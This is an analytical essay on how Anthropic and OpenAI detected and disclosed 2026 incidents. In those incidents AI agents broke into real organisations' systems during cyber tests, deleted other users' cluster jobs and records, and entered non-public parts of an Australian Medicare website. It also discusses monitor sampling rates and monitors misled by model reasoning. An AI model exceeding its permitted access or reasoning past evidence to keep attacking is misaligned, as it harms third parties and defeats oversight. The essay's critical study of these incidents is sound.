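Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, which had made it less sure of its arguments, though it added that they probably still supported "very low". The instance of Claude that reviewed the draft wrote that senior staff had disagreed about the change.

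The report covers events up to 15 July, but Anthropic was right to include these later disclosures, since a rating that ignored them would have been out of date when published. One disclosure concerned AISI's own testing. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AISI ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI made this public on 4 August, a week after the last run. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it raised its rating.

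Thezvi is inclined to call the risk "medium", but points out that nobody has strictly defined these labels. Readers can therefore tell that Anthropic is more worried than in February, but not how much more.

Anthropic disclosed several other failures in August. In one, an employee's use of AI was neither logged nor monitored, and an agent working for that employee deleted many other jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

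Anthropic also estimated that its training had accidentally used a model's written reasoning to assign rewards in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. METR's questions had already exposed a version of this problem during the 2025 pilot. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost all the causes, then found more. When a company has to correct the same claim twice, it should become less confident in its fixes as well as in the claim.

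### Claude's break-ins during tests

Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

- On Thursday 23 July, staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs. They found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day.
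- On Friday 24 July, they identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.
- On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified the organisations and Irregular, the evaluator that had built the tests. It managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.
- On Thursday 30 July, it published its findings.

Anthropic acted quickly once it looked, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, neither company knew this was false. Reviewing more of the transcripts at the time could have revealed the mistake. According to the blog post on the Risk Report, Anthropic's monitoring sampled only 0.2% of the category of internal traffic in which the incidents occurred, so any single harmful step had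 about a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled.

The July search was also incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. That set revealed the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems about seven months before anyone at Anthropic knew.

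Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four is encouraging, but four is a small number. If the search caught each serious incident independently with the same probability, four successes out of four would be compatible with a probability as low as 47%. Staff also knew about these four when they designed the search, which makes the test easier. Using Claude as the reviewer raises a more specific worry. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The 481-million search found the incident, so it evidently didn't fail in the same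 way in that case.

### What Anthropic took back

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought Claude had attacked real organisations because the model believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model still took harmful actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards continuing. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

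In July, Anthropic had drawn "cautious optimism" partly from its newest model stopping by itself once it realised its target was real. In most of the reruns, the same model kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also disclosed later that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to one of the organisations, which the company had not mentioned in July.

Anthropic had good reason to report without waiting, despite these corrections. The organisations needed to know at once, and other developers could start checking their own tests. Anthropic's mistake was to publish a theory of the model's motives along with the facts, after a week's work. It could have written "we don't yet know why Claude did this", which would not have needed correcting.

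Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. They must also state the limits in the prompt, because an instruction such as "you should not access the internet" is clear even if somebody has left a connection open. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

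In a simulated version of one of these tests, newer models behaved better but still took severely harmful actions. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic has also given METR eight weeks, with the option of more, to investigate independently. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

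### Congress asks for the logs

The Office of Rep. Casar sent Anthropic a first set of questions on 10 August. Casar found the company's reply of 24 August insufficient. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or fully answered most of the questions. Among other things, he wanted to know:

- how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment, and whom Anthropic had told;
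- which of the company's internal systems a compromised model could reach;
- whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July;
- when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders, those affected and the government.

Some of the questions are hard to answer quickly, because counting every time a model has gone outside its environment requires a kind of search that Anthropic had only just learned to do. But a company can describe its own reporting rules in an afternoon. Casar also had a good point about Anthropic's claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents, because nobody outside the company could test that claim without the logs. Anthropic later reported that one set of safeguards would have blocked all three original incidents and another would have blocked only two. It also published the transcript of the Mythos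 5 incident.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* confirms that Anthropic had found the January case in August. Anthropic's post of 31 August still mentioned only three incidents. It may have wanted to notify those affected first, but it could have warned readers that the number might rise.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to the dates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI found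 no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

The Australian government made the incident public later that month. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems might also have been compromised. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports delays within the government as well.

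Either OpenAI took most of the summer to find out what its agent had done, or it knew and did not say. Better monitoring would fix the first problem, but the second requires a rule on who must tell whom and by when. OpenAI has had both problems in other cases. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI noticed the attack only well after others had contained it. But in its own report on that incident, which Casar cites, OpenAI acknowledges that a team had seen the models communicating without permission in late May and that nobody passed on how serious this was.

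OpenAI also failed to disclose that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about the agents' activity for weeks.

The company has since become more open. It published a full technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, and by 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Other developers can use these cases to look for the same behaviour in their own agents. But for the people whose systems the agents had entered in May or June, October was too late to limit the damage.

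### How each company followed the steps

| Step | Anthropic's missing filters | Anthropic's test incidents | OpenAI and Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Missed for eleven months | Missed for up to seven months | Slow, or known and not passed on |
| Preserve records | Partly: logging of flags was off, but transcripts survived | Done | At least enough for OpenAI to review what the agent reached |
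| Tell those affected | No specific victims known | Started three days after finding the first three incidents; all now notified | Missed: 84 days after the access |
| Tell the regulator | Any notice would be confidential | Anthropic did not fully answer Congress on whom it had told | Services Australia, itself a government agency, heard on 10 September |
| Reassess the rating | Done, including the February rating | Done, before the investigation was complete | OpenAI has no regular company-wide rating to correct |
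| Publish | About four months after the gap closed | Six days after finding the first three incidents | Two weeks after the notice, by the Australian government |
| Search for similar cases | Anthropic thinks others are likely | Done twice, because the first search was incomplete | Broader: 19 cases published by mid-October |

Detection was the weakest step for both companies. Anthropic found its first three incidents because of OpenAI's public disclosure, learned from an outside tip about the contractors who had used Mythos Preview, and found the January case while preparing documents for an outside investigator. This suggests that companies find more of their own failures when outsiders ask about them.

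The companies differed most clearly in how quickly they told the victims. Anthropic took a weekend after identifying its first three incidents, while OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the Medicare agency. These delays aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's is measured from discovery and OpenAI's from the event. Measured from the event, the organisation that Claude attacked in April also waited about three months to be told, and the victims of the January incident waited longer.

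### Reports that came late or not at all

A company can also fail to report when no incident has occurred. In 2025 several developers released models before or without the documents that should have accompanied them. OpenAI launched its "deep research" agent on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

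The companies' explanations depended mostly on how they defined terms. Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", although the public could already use it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment. California's law has since left companies less room to argue this way, because its deadline for the transparency report doesn't depend on what the company calls the release.

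Missed deadlines can be trivial. Anthropic once finished a set of evaluations three days after its policy's three-month limit and reported the delay itself. It explained that the extra time had improved the tests, then lengthened the interval to six months. Extending a deadline is reasonable when the original one produces rushed work, but deadlines don't constrain a company that relaxes them whenever it misses one.

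A more serious dispute is whether Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview within the 30 days that its policy allows for a much riskier internal model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, so it was late if the 30 days began before 8 March. The company was already training the model in February, but training alone doesn't start the 30-day period. The start date depends on when staff began using the model and when Anthropic recognised, or should have recognised, how much riskier it was. A company that decides when it has recognised a risk can postpone its own deadline. It would be better to count from the first day of internal use, which an auditor can look up. In May, Anthropic revised its rules for these updates on individual models.

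Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic corrected it and listed the changes at the front. One correction clarified that red-teamers had tested only a key component of its monitoring system. The original wording would have led readers to trust the monitoring too much. A dated list of changes takes a few minutes to write, and without it, people who had read the first version would have had no reason to look again.

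### What the public indexes measure

Two outside indexes compare companies. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to their models' effects on society. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition changed the questions and added companies. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

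The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes the AI Safety Index. For its December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range.

Companies earn points on the transparency index for disclosing bad news as well as good, so admitting to a filter failure would not lower a company's score. But the index doesn't measure whether the disclosures are true or complete. IBM's score has little to do with catastrophic risk, since IBM doesn't build the most dangerous models. The safety index is closer to the subject of a risk report, but its grades depend on the judgement of a few experts, who work largely from what companies publish or choose to tell them. Neither index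 would have detected the missing biology filters. Both editions came out before the incidents of 2026, so they don't cover how well each company handled them.

### Does candour pay?

Anthropic disclosed more about its failures in August than any competitor, and much of the coverage made it look like the most dangerous company in the industry. The OECD's incident monitor recorded the disclosure itself as an incident or hazard, under the title *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so a reader who only counted incidents would conclude that those rivals were safer.

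There is also evidence on the other side. Thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to admit them, and took the August disclosures as a modestly good sign. In Australia, much of the anger at OpenAI over Medicare was about how long it stayed silent. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

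Hiding a failure hurts a company only if somebody finds out. For example, if admitting a failure would cost $10 million in lost business, and being caught hiding it would cost $50 million, then hiding it costs less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Most victims of a break-in will eventually notice something, so companies have some reason to disclose break-ins. A filter that failed silently inside the company is much less likely to be discovered, so voluntary disclosure matters most for failures of this kind.

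Regulators can change these numbers. Audits and whistleblower protections make exposure more likely, and penalizing companies more for hiding an incident than for having one makes concealment more expensive. If exposure cost $200 million instead of $50 million, hiding the failure would pay only when the chance of exposure was below 5%.

Governments can also encourage honesty by reducing penalties for those who report their own mistakes. The American aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for an unintentional violation if they report it to a confidential safety programme within ten days, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. A similar rule for AI companies could waive the fine for a late or mistaken report if the company found the problem itself, told those affected promptly and published it. The rule should not excuse the harm, or a company could break into a hospital's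 systems and escape liability by publishing an account of what it did.

Readers and journalists could ask how thoroughly each company searched for incidents. Anthropic found four serious incidents after searching 481 million transcripts. A competitor that reported none after searching a thousand would provide almost no evidence that it is safer. If every developer had to publish the number of transcripts it searched, its search method and the share of its traffic it monitors, companies reporting no incidents would have to show that they had looked for them.

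Anthropic admitted in August that it had again trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude, because its filters had been misconfigured for several generations of models. Aaron Scher, quoted by thezvi, praised the company for disclosing this but said that this was not the kind of competence that would survive superintelligence. Both judgements are fair. A company deserves credit for disclosing a failure, but it should get credit for fixing it only when someone outside the company has checked that the fix works.
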